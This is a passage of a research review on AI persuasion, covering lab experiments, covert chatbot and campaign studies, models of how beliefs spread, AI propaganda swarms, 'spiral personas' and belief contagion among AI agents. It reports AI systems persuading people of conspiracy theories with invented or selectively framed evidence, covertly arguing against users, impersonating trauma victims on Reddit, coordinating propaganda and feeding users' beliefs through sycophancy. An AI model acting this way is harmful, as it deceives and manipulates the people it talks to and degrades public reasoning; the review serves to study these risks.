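No individual amateur or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people from the various groups. The 48% figure is the closest thing to an adoption rate in these studies. It is well below the nine in ten in the water example, and it probably includes many people who were only mildly opposed. The policies were also ordinary political ones, although other work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy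 theories.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary giving from donations of fractions of a pound. The results do show that people acted on what they had heard, at least when doing so cost them little.

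### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's whole advantage came from writing so much so quickly, which let it fit about 37 checkable claims into a conversation.

To test the idea, the researchers made the AI reply about as slowly as a debater and at about the same length. It then made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. People talked to the slowed AI for as many turns as to the fast one, so the fast AI hadn't won by holding their attention for longer. They rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, but their enjoyment ratings fell only about half as much.

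The test doesn't separate speed from length, because the researchers changed both at once. It also doesn't show why making many claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or have too little time to think of objections.

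*Just the Facts* (2026) found that halving the length of an AI's replies in conversations about conspiracy theories didn't detectably weaken its effect, which gives some reason to doubt that volume always matters. But that AI still made about 18 claims per conversation, down from 26, a much smaller cut than from 37 to 12.

Typing also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for an answer, and people speak much faster than they type. A canvasser talking to someone in person might therefore close some of the gap with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to speech, or to a persuader the listener already knows and trusts.

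If volume is the main cause of persuasion, listeners are poorly protected against false claims. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and they had little chance to check claims in a fast exchange.

### How much lasts

Much of the change in opinion fades within weeks. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

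In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers again after five to ten months (median ten). Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect on opinions seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About a seventh of it was left after ten months, whereas almost none would have been if 60% had disappeared every month. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. When participants got a new £1 bonus then, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than the others.

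When the effect of persuasion fades, fewer people hold the new opinion and it can't spread as far, because people who have returned to their old opinion have little reason to pass on the new one. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, and many people talk to the same chatbot every day.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 3,160 chatbot users, randomly divided into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

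Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long political argument.

The experiment measures exposure and adoption together, which makes it more realistic but harder to interpret. The covert chatbot could act only when a user raised the subject, which many may rarely have done, so its individual remarks could have been quite persuasive even if the overall effect was small. The effect of the open conversation also had less time to fade. But even if two-thirds of it later faded, the remaining 0.12 standard deviations would be more than three times the covert effect.

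The chatbot in the experiment didn't steer conversations towards politics, but a company could design one that did. Users might notice or find it annoying. A shift of one percentage point across ten million users would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election if they all moved in the same direction. In the experiment, people moved in different directions because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed.

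### Few people want the conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies pay people to receive the message, but a campaign has to get people's attention on its own.

During the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns had AI systems text voters and discuss the issues with them. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at one firm says the firm sent more than 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign in which 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more.

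Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% reply. If talking to the chatbot moved these 17,000 people as much as the open conversation moved participants in the covert persuasion experiment, about 3,600 of them would change their answer on the policy. That is 0.36% of the people texted, compared with 21% of those who had the conversation. Even this estimate is generous, because most people who reply to a text won't go on to have a long discussion.

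Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that persuading one voter by AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is a useful saving for a campaign but not a transformative one, even though AI can produce the conversation itself for very little. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

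*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a field experiment that avoided the attention problem by using a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, and Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. The AI also posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor, and the researchers dropped the study after a backlash. The experiment shows that AI can change minds outside a survey, even when competing with people, but few places online have such willing listeners.

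### Searching for effects in the wild

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, but he finds almost none. Campaigns in the midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races Democrats did about four points better.

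This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the AI was used to make advertisements and the experiments found that much of AI's advantage comes from conversation. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. An effect of half a point would be impossible to detect when the polls were off by four points. The result does count against an effect so large that whoever spent most on AI would win easily.

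Tadepalli's other evidence is about foreign groups that use ChatGPT for covert propaganda. OpenAI has published reports on such groups since 2024. None of the five campaigns in its first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli also cites the Midas Project, a watchdog group that found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He thinks the accounts achieved little, but he did not measure their effect.

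OpenAI's reports are better evidence, but OpenAI made the product the operators used, and it can describe only the campaigns it caught. The first report is also from 2024, when AI models were less persuasive than they are now.

### Effects that are hidden or still to come

People persuaded by a covert AI account probably don't know it. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind because of a post by an unknown account, but people can't answer this reliably because they often forget where they picked up an opinion. Campaigns that succeed partly by avoiding detection are also less likely to appear in the record. Small or local effects are therefore hard to rule out. These points are a much weaker defence of claims about large effects, which should show up in polls or votes whether or not anyone traces their cause.

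Laboratory tests may also understate how persuasive AI can be. Linch points out that academic studies lag behind the newest models and that researchers face ethical limits a propagandist would ignore. But he gives more weight to the lack of visible effects. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and winning attention as well as arguing. This is compatible with AI's victory over champion debaters, because the contest tested only arguing and neither side had to find a listener.

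Campaigns have had little time to learn how to use the technology. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. Better targeting might raise the reply rate, but voters might start to ignore these messages as they get more of them.

Researchers might find that chatbots have larger effects on voters in small local elections than in a presidential race, because voters who know nothing about a race have no settled opinion to defend. Voters who ask a chatbot about the race have also already given it their attention, so it doesn't have to contact them first. Marketplace describes a candidate for a regional transport board in the Denver area who found that chatbots often couldn't identify the office or any candidates for it. He got profiles of himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election information site, so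 that chatbots would have information to draw on.

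## Whether people persuaded by AI would spread the belief further

Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly measured effects on the people who talked to an AI model, not on the friends and relatives those people talked to afterwards. Some writers on the long-term risks of AI fear that persuasive systems could change the beliefs of whole societies, but researchers mostly haven't measured how far the effects spread beyond the original conversations.

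### Fears for the long term

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools*, written in 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes a world in which religions, political movements and other ideologies use AI to keep members loyal and recruit outsiders. The tools include chatbots and a "coach" that advises a human persuader on what to say to a particular person. Kokotajlo expects the biggest groups to have the most money and data for these tools, which would leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

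He worries most that people would reason less well together. A society that reasons badly is slower to notice and solve problems, including dangers from AI, and is more prone to war, revolution and terrorism. AI persuasion could therefore do great harm without spreading any belief that is dangerous in itself.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is unlikely to drive the world insane, and expects persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improve too. He gives a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. But he also argues that a tool which helped an idea replicate 10% more would be a big deal. That is true mainly of ideas already near the threshold, since 10% more would push an R of 0.95 above 1 but only raise an R of 0.5 to 0.55.

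Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but human time is too scarce for anyone to hire a charismatic friend for every voter. AI companions, tutors and assistants could fill that role. Barnes doubts that a short conversation with an untrusted stranger could change how people act in important ways, because humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, and any easy trick should have stopped working long ago. However, an AI system could keep influencing people without persuading them permanently, as long as they trusted it and came back before the effect wore off.

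Parents and preachers now pass on an ideology imperfectly, and its truth partly affects whether it succeeds. Barnes fears that AI would pass ideologies on much more faithfully and so favour those most focused on expansion. In the worst case, the result might be isolated groups that can't cooperate, or authoritarian governments that never fall. Barnes rates this threat at perhaps a tenth of the more standard danger from misaligned AI, and gives a 15% chance that the strongest kind of persuasion becomes possible early enough to matter, but calls such numbers "very made-up".

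Kokotajlo thinks collective reasoning has probably got worse in the internet era, but Barnes suspects that most past alarms of this kind were mistaken. Neither offers much evidence. The claim that worse reasoning would raise other risks is plausible but hard to test.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) worry more about speed. A movement normally persuades some people, who then persuade others, and this gives opponents time to respond. An AI system that talked to millions of people at once could skip those steps, and political institutions may be unprepared for such sudden change. Burtell and Woodside also fear that human beliefs could come to depend on the few people who run the systems, or on whatever the systems have an incentive to promote, so that humanity gradually loses control of its future. They add that nobody fully controls an idea after releasing it. Upton Sinclair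 wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but its readers demanded safer food instead.

Much of this could happen without a cascade, because the millions of people in Burtell and Woodside's example, like the users of Barnes's companions, would get their beliefs directly from an AI system. Switching off the system would end that kind of spread, but it would not end a self-sustaining cascade.

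### Two ways to pass on a belief

Someone whom a chatbot has convinced can repeat its case to other people or tell them to try the chatbot themselves. Suppose the average adopter discusses the belief with c people and convinces a share q of them. The adopter also gets a people to talk to the chatbot, which convinces a share p of them. Then

R = cq + ap.

Nobody has measured these four numbers for a belief that an AI system promotes, so the following values are only illustrative. If c is 5, q is 0.08, a is 0.5 and p is 0.3,

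R = (5 × 0.08) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.

Each seed then leads to about 2.2 adopters, including the seed, and the belief dies out once the chatbot stops persuading new people.

In this example, the chatbot is nearly four times as convincing as a human adopter but accounts for only about a quarter of the new believers, because few people talk to it. Even if it convinced everyone it talked to, R would rise only to 0.9, still below 1. With p at 0.3, R reaches 1 only if a, the number of people the average adopter sends to the chatbot, rises from 0.5 to 2.

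That is a big increase. For example, a would be 0.5 if ten friends heard about the chatbot and one in twenty of them had the conversation. With the same ten friends, one in five would have to have it for a to be 2. About one in 86 unsolicited campaign texts led to a conversation. A friend's recommendation should work better than that, but people ignore most of their friends' recommendations too.

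Even if referrals pushed R above 1, the cascade would depend on the chatbot. If its owner switched it off, R would fall to cq, or 0.4 in the example. An AI model that anyone can download is harder to switch off, so a movement that ran its own copies could keep referring people to them for years. For a belief to outlast the AI, cq alone has to exceed 1, which means that adopters who each talk to five people would have to convince more than one in five of them.

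Kokotajlo's coach would raise q because it helps the human adopter. He imagines a coach that makes a request 30% more likely to succeed, which would raise q from 0.08 to 0.104 and cq from 0.4 to 0.52, still far below 1. Like the chatbot, the coach helps only while it is available, apart from what its users learn from it.

### What survives retelling

When someone repeats an AI system's argument, most of the system's persuasive skill is lost. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over coached champion debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. A person repeating the argument over lunch can say even less. He may remember three of its dozens of claims, and if a colleague raises an objection that didn't come up in his conversation with the AI, he has to answer it himself.

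Experiments on retelling show the same kind of loss. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) describes research by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim on news stories passed from person to person. With each retelling, the story lost facts and became more opinionated and more negative. In an article for LSE (2019), the political scientist Taylor Carlson reports that people who heard about politics from another person learned less than people who read the news themselves, unless their informant knew more than they did and belonged to the same party.

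However, people who learn fewer facts aren't necessarily harder to persuade. Druckman, Levendusky and McLain (2018) found in *No Need to Watch* that people who had watched partisan television persuaded others who hadn't. *Spreading Partisan Word*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that talking with viewers may even change opinions more than watching the programme does. A retold argument loses detail, but it comes from somebody the listener may know and trust, so q could be higher than the loss of facts suggests. A study of group discussion can't show how often people would raise the subject on their own, which also affects R.

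In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) tested whether a message given to one person also influenced someone they lived with. In two field experiments, canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever answered the door either to vote or, as a placebo, to recycle. Because of the placebo, both groups included only households where someone answered the door. Nickerson then checked whether the other resident voted.

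About 60% of a canvasser's effect on the person who answered the door passed to the other resident, who had not spoken to the canvasser. If the first person became ten percentage points more likely to vote, the second became about six points more likely to.

This is strong influence, and the random assignment rules out the explanation that couples vote alike only because similar people marry. But it applies to one listener who shares a home with the speaker, and most people have few contacts that close. Influence that stays within a two-person household also ends after one step. Voting is also easier to pass on than a conspiracy theory. It is easier to bring up, the second resident probably approves of it already, and the two can go to the polling station together.

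### Conspiracy theories and what people would post

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both people's belief in conspiracy theories and their willingness to spread them. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories to be false.

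The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
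| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth new model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

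On average, then, truth had no clear advantage unless the model itself created one. Large changes of mind, however, were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Even so, participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracies made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

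The instruction to be truthful worked partly because, in about 15% of conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory, and belief in those cases fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about two-thirds as persuasive as the standard version. It selected suggestive facts and left out their context, so checking each claim separately wouldn't have exposed the deception.

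Corrections worked very well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. One participant in the second study was 49% confident at the start that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, 99% confident after the first conversation, and 10% confident after the correction. These corrections came within minutes from a model that had read the whole first conversation. People misled outside a study would rarely get such a prompt or thorough correction, and they might have told someone else before it came.

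In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only about 9 points each with Claude and Grok, and 4 with Gemini. None of these three increases was statistically significant.

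Claude, Grok and Gemini had therefore changed what people believed but had little effect on what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about posting something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. The difference between the two sides was just as large among people whose own belief hadn't moved towards the AI's position, which fits this explanation.

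An increase of nine points, if real, would not be negligible. Suppose a hundred conversations produce thirty new believers, as in the illustration above, and lead nine extra people to post. If posting were the only way to spread the belief, each of the nine posts would have to convince more than three readers to bring R to 1. On Twitter, by comparison, each post of a link led to an average of about 0.25 further posts.

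The researchers measured only what participants said they would share, because inducing people to publish conspiracy theories would be unethical. Posting publicly is also a demanding test, since someone who would never say online that the Moon landings were faked might still tell a brother. The participants began unsure, and many probably ended up only leaning towards the theory, whereas most movements grow through their most committed members. Finally, conspiracy theories are unusually embarrassing, so the same people might still readily repeat an AI system's case for a tax cut or its accurate description of how to get past a lock.

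### Making a belief look popular

AI-run fake accounts could help a belief spread even if the people repeating it argue badly. Many people adopt an idea only after several contacts seem to hold it, and AI systems can pose as those contacts. A friend's weak argument may be enough to persuade someone who has already seen the claim from a dozen seemingly independent people.

In the town of 10,000 described earlier, each resident has ten friends and believes the water rumour once three of them do, so the rumour doesn't spread from a hundred scattered believers. Suppose every resident also follows two fake accounts that pose as worried neighbours, and counts them as friends. One friend who really believes the rumour is then enough to convince a resident. About 950 residents have at least one friend among the hundred, and once they adopt the rumour, the town has about 1,050 real believers. If the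 platform deletes every fake account after this first round, the rumour will still spread, because enough residents have three friends who really believe it.

The example assumes that people give a stranger's account as much weight as a friend's. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, found a much weaker effect. Propagandists often post the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as "CopyPasta". The researchers took such posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 American election was stolen and one about a supposed plot behind the COVID-19 pandemic, and had ChatGPT reword them to make "AIPasta". They then showed 1,200 Americans sets of ten posts. In some sets, seven of the ten repeated a campaign's message.

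People who saw the reworded posts gave higher estimates of public support for the campaign's broad story than the comparison group did, though the margin of error around that difference extended almost to zero. The exact copies had no clear effect on perceived support. But the difference between the reworded posts and the copies was too small to distinguish from chance, so the study doesn't establish that AI rewording creates a stronger impression of consensus than copying does.

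Repeating a post, whether in exact copies or reworded versions, didn't clearly raise belief overall. In an exploratory analysis, reworded posts increased Republicans' belief in the exact claim more than Democrats'. Exact copies made people less willing to share a post, while reworded ones left their willingness about the same as in the comparison group. Rewording may therefore avoid putting people off, which would keep a message circulating longer.

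The test may have understated the danger. It used famous claims that most participants already rejected, and the posts raised perceived support more among people less familiar with the subject, so similar posts might help a new rumour more. Participants also saw all the posts in one sitting, and the researchers used an old model. Software for detecting AI-written text did little better than chance at distinguishing the reworded posts from the originals.

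Fake supporters may be more persuasive inside a conversation. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) reports an experiment in which each participant joined a text chat with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the participant and the other agent. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent appeared to be persuaded and less when it held out. They also became more accepting at the moment it gave in. A propagandist could run both agents, using one to argue and the other to appear persuaded.

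AI accounts can also change whom people listen to. In an experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70% of participants who could follow an AI bot did so at least once. They also tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's. The bot's position was accurate, and the change helped them. A dishonest bot might bring together people who would reinforce one another's mistakes after it was gone, although the study didn't test that.

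### Swarms of AI accounts

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of *malicious AI swarms*, groups of AI agents that combine these techniques. In their definition, the agents have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they say. They adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could join many separate communities and make a claim seem popular in all of them. People who took the apparent agreement as evidence might then share the claim themselves.

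If people persuaded by AI went on to persuade others, the belief would spread in a cascade rather than only from a common source. This last step is also the least certain. Schroeder and colleagues say such harms depend on how platforms rank posts and moderate accounts, and that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on trusted news outlets. They also cite Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

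AI removes some of the limits on an operation run by people. *Generative propaganda*, a study of a real state-backed campaign, found evidence that AI tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. But the Russian operation's narrow audience suggests that limited output wasn't its only problem. A swarm would have to do better at attracting attention from people outside a small, already interested group.

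It is unclear whether honest groups could respond with their own swarms. Schroeder and colleagues think they would be at a disadvantage, because outrage spreads better than civil argument and honest groups can't use deception. Costello's fourth study gives some reason for hope, since participants were much more willing to post corrections than conspiracy theories. But they had just had a long personal conversation about the subject, which few social media users would have with an honest swarm.

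Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated such a campaign in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten AI agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag on an imitation of Twitter, where forty other agents played ordinary users. The researchers based these forty on real Twitter profiles from the 2020 American election and made half of them sympathetic to the campaign. They ran three versions of the simulation. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they held regular strategy meetings as well.

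The AI campaigners were almost as effective when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. The share of their reposts that were of one another's messages rose from 82% to 96%, and they copied approaches that had worked for their teammates. No human told them to do this. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the researchers later got consistent results with 500 agents.

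The campaigners also got more reposts from ordinary users when they held meetings, an average of 1.19 per post compared with 0.75 when they knew only their goal. These figures count only direct reposts of the campaign's own messages, so 1.19 does not show that R exceeded 1. R would depend on how many further users each of those reposts recruited.

The chain lengths are more informative. They averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 steps, so at least four in ten posts drew no repost or comment, and at most three in ten got beyond the first step. The campaign spread its message mostly by broadcasting it, and better coordination widened the broadcasts much more than it lengthened the chains. However, a network of fifty agents leaves little room for long chains, and using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it.

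Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated propaganda of this kind is already technically possible. In the simulation, the campaigners organised themselves with very little help, which supports his claim. The simulation is much weaker evidence of how the public would respond, because the forty ordinary users were also AI models, which may pick up a slogan from one another more easily than people would.

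## Beliefs that pass through AI systems

AI systems can pick up ideas from people and from one another and pass them on. In May 2024 Google's AI started recommending glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, a tip that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it. According to *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, AI systems were soon citing the journalist's article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. The recipe could spread from a person to an AI system, back to a person and on to more AI systems without anyone having to believe it.

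### Spiral personas

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users came to believe that their chatbot had woken up. Each chatbot had taken on a lasting character, often with its own name, that wrote about its awareness, its wish to be remembered and, repeatedly, spirals. These characters became known as *spiral personas*. Many users posted their persona's manifestos on Reddit, where other people could read them and paste them into their own chatbots.

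An investigator who searched Reddit and a few other sites by hand found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sharp increase at the start of April. In the vast majority of cases the persona first appeared in GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had updated on 27 March. A typical user introduced the persona to several forums and then let it write more and more of the posts. Many users and their personas then worked together on short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in a stranger's chatbot, and on longer files that could restore a particular persona on another company's model. Some published manifestos in the hope that future models would learn from them in training.

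By the autumn the investigator had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users at the time, so even 20,000 cases would have been roughly one user in 10,000. Some of these people lost touch with reality, though most didn't. The investigator tried a few of the starter prompts, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. But nobody counted how many readers tried one, so we can't calculate how many new users each user recruited.

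### A parasite or a shared source?

The investigator compared the harmful personas to parasites, which live off a host and often change its behaviour in ways that help them spread. Another writer refined the analogy, arguing that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied and the persona is only a symptom of it. A friendly persona could then still belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. A persona that seems to suffer might also spread better than a contented one, because users take pity on it. A persona's apparent niceness is therefore weak evidence that the pattern behind it is harmless.

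Critics object that a parasite's hosts don't usually volunteer, whereas people who campaign for a chatbot's rights do so because they think it is conscious. They may be mistaken, but they seem more like misguided altruists than infected ants. Critics also point out that a theory can't predict which texts users will choose to post if it ignores what those users believe. Others doubt that natural selection among personas had much effect. A model that developers have trained to please people may simply produce mystical talk when a user responds well to it.

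The evidence fits that last explanation best. Some users were upset to find strangers posting "their" insights and suspected theft, but each had apparently got the same ideas from their own chatbot. This is common-source spread, with GPT-4o as the source. Two of Anthropic's Claude models drifted into similar spiritual talk, and they can't have learned it from the Reddit posts, because their training data predated the April surge.

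OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Users campaigned for its return and got it back within days, but the phenomenon had already started to decline. When the investigator checked the recorded cases again in December, only about half were still active. Early in 2026 a moderator of one AI safety forum estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another observer thought that new cases had stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

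These are impressions rather than counts, and some users would have lost interest anyway. Still, one would expect a decline if users and their starter prompts each produced fewer than one new case on average. Some users kept their personas by moving them to other companies' models, but too few new people seem to have joined to prevent a decline.

One prediction could still support the parasite theory. If selection is strong, the personas should have split by late 2026 into distinct varieties, some suited to keeping one user for years and others to spreading quickly through a forum. If they are all still alike, the theory's own proponent would count that against it.

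### How a user and a chatbot reinforce each other

A chatbot doesn't need a persona to strengthen a false belief. It only has to agree a little too readily. Suppose that each time a user becomes one point more confident of an idea, on a scale of 100, the chatbot's next reply leans *a* points further towards it, and that each of those points raises the user's confidence by *b* points. A nudge of one point then grows to

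1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab).

This is the formula for the number of adopters per seed, with ab in place of R. If the chatbot mirrors the user exactly (a = 1) and the user takes it half seriously (b = 0.5), the nudge doubles. If the chatbot exaggerates the user's enthusiasm (a = 1.8) and b stays at 0.5, the nudge grows tenfold. Once ab passes 1, the user's confidence climbs until it reaches the top of the scale. The user is now much more committed to the idea and may bring it up more often, although nobody new has adopted it.

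Qiu and colleagues (2025) extend this loop to a whole society in what they call the *lock-in hypothesis*. Language models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users. Developers then train new models on text that the old ones have influenced. Qiu and colleagues suggest this cycle could narrow the range of opinion and eventually entrench false beliefs.

The strength of the loop depends on how strongly users as a group influence the model and how strongly it influences them, not on how many users there are. Each person has little influence on a model that learns from a million people, but the model's output reaches all of them, so the size of the audience cancels out the dilution in training. Suppose a one-point shift in one user moves the model by half a millionth of a point, and a one-point shift in the model moves every user by 0.4 points. The first user's shift then moves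 each user by 0.2 millionths of a point, which adds up to 0.2 points across a million users.

Qiu and colleagues tested the lock-in hypothesis in simulations and on records of real ChatGPT use. In the records, the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after new versions of the model came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with lock-in, but a new version may also attract different users or lead the same users to bring it different tasks, and either could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs.

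### AI agents that persuade one another

AI agents now read, summarise and act on what other agents have written, so a belief can pass through several of them before a person sees it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how peer endorsements affect whether a language model adopts a belief. They showed two small models a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston and said how many of ten peers had accepted it. As in complex contagion, the models were unlikely to accept the forecast below a threshold number of endorsements and likely to accept it above that number. For one of the models, the threshold for a plausible forecast was about three endorsements from experts, or more than nine from unreliable peers.

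The researchers then linked 30 agents in a network. With the main model, a forecast reached 67% of agents on average when the network was clustered and 43% when it was random, a pattern similar to that in Centola's health-forum experiment with people. They also added permanent believers until every agent agreed, and the consensus held when they gradually removed this pressure, even for implausible forecasts.

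The belief seemed to persist without its source, partly because the researchers' standard prompt told each agent that it tends to accept a claim when enough trusted peers do. The experiment also couldn't show whether the belief would keep spreading, because every agent already accepted it.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents evidence to read as well as a count of supporters. In each group of six, one agent promoted an invented claim and the other five judged it over ten rounds. Each round, the agents searched a simulated web, read their neighbours' messages and updated their private notes. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find later.

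When the researchers simply asked ten models about the 540 claims, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, with average acceptance of 35%. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen family, acceptance rose from 85% for the 8-billion-parameter version to nearly 95% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

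In a further test on two small models, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter halfway through. Five rounds later, acceptance had moved by less than one percentage point. However, the promoter's articles stayed online, so the common source was never fully removed. Acceptance also stayed high in a version where the other agents published nothing, so articles by converts weren't needed to sustain it. A correction sent to every agent cut acceptance from 84% to 28%, while a general reminder to think independently only lowered it to 80%.

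It is understandable that the agents accepted the claims, since they were about things that don't exist and nothing on the simulated web contradicted them. The real web can also lack contradicting information. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation that found paid services had posted many articles about a smart wristband that nobody makes. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband as a top choice.

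*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracked every message in 4,400 simulations to find out how much of the persuading was done by ordinary agents rather than those instructed to persuade. In each simulation, a network of 18 to 42 agents discussed a policy for ten rounds. In half of the runs a single agent argued for the policy, and in the other half a rival also argued against it. With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved towards its position, but only 22% to 52% did in the densest one. With a rival present, average opinion ended up close to the underlying model's default view of the policy, measured when no agent was arguing for or against it.

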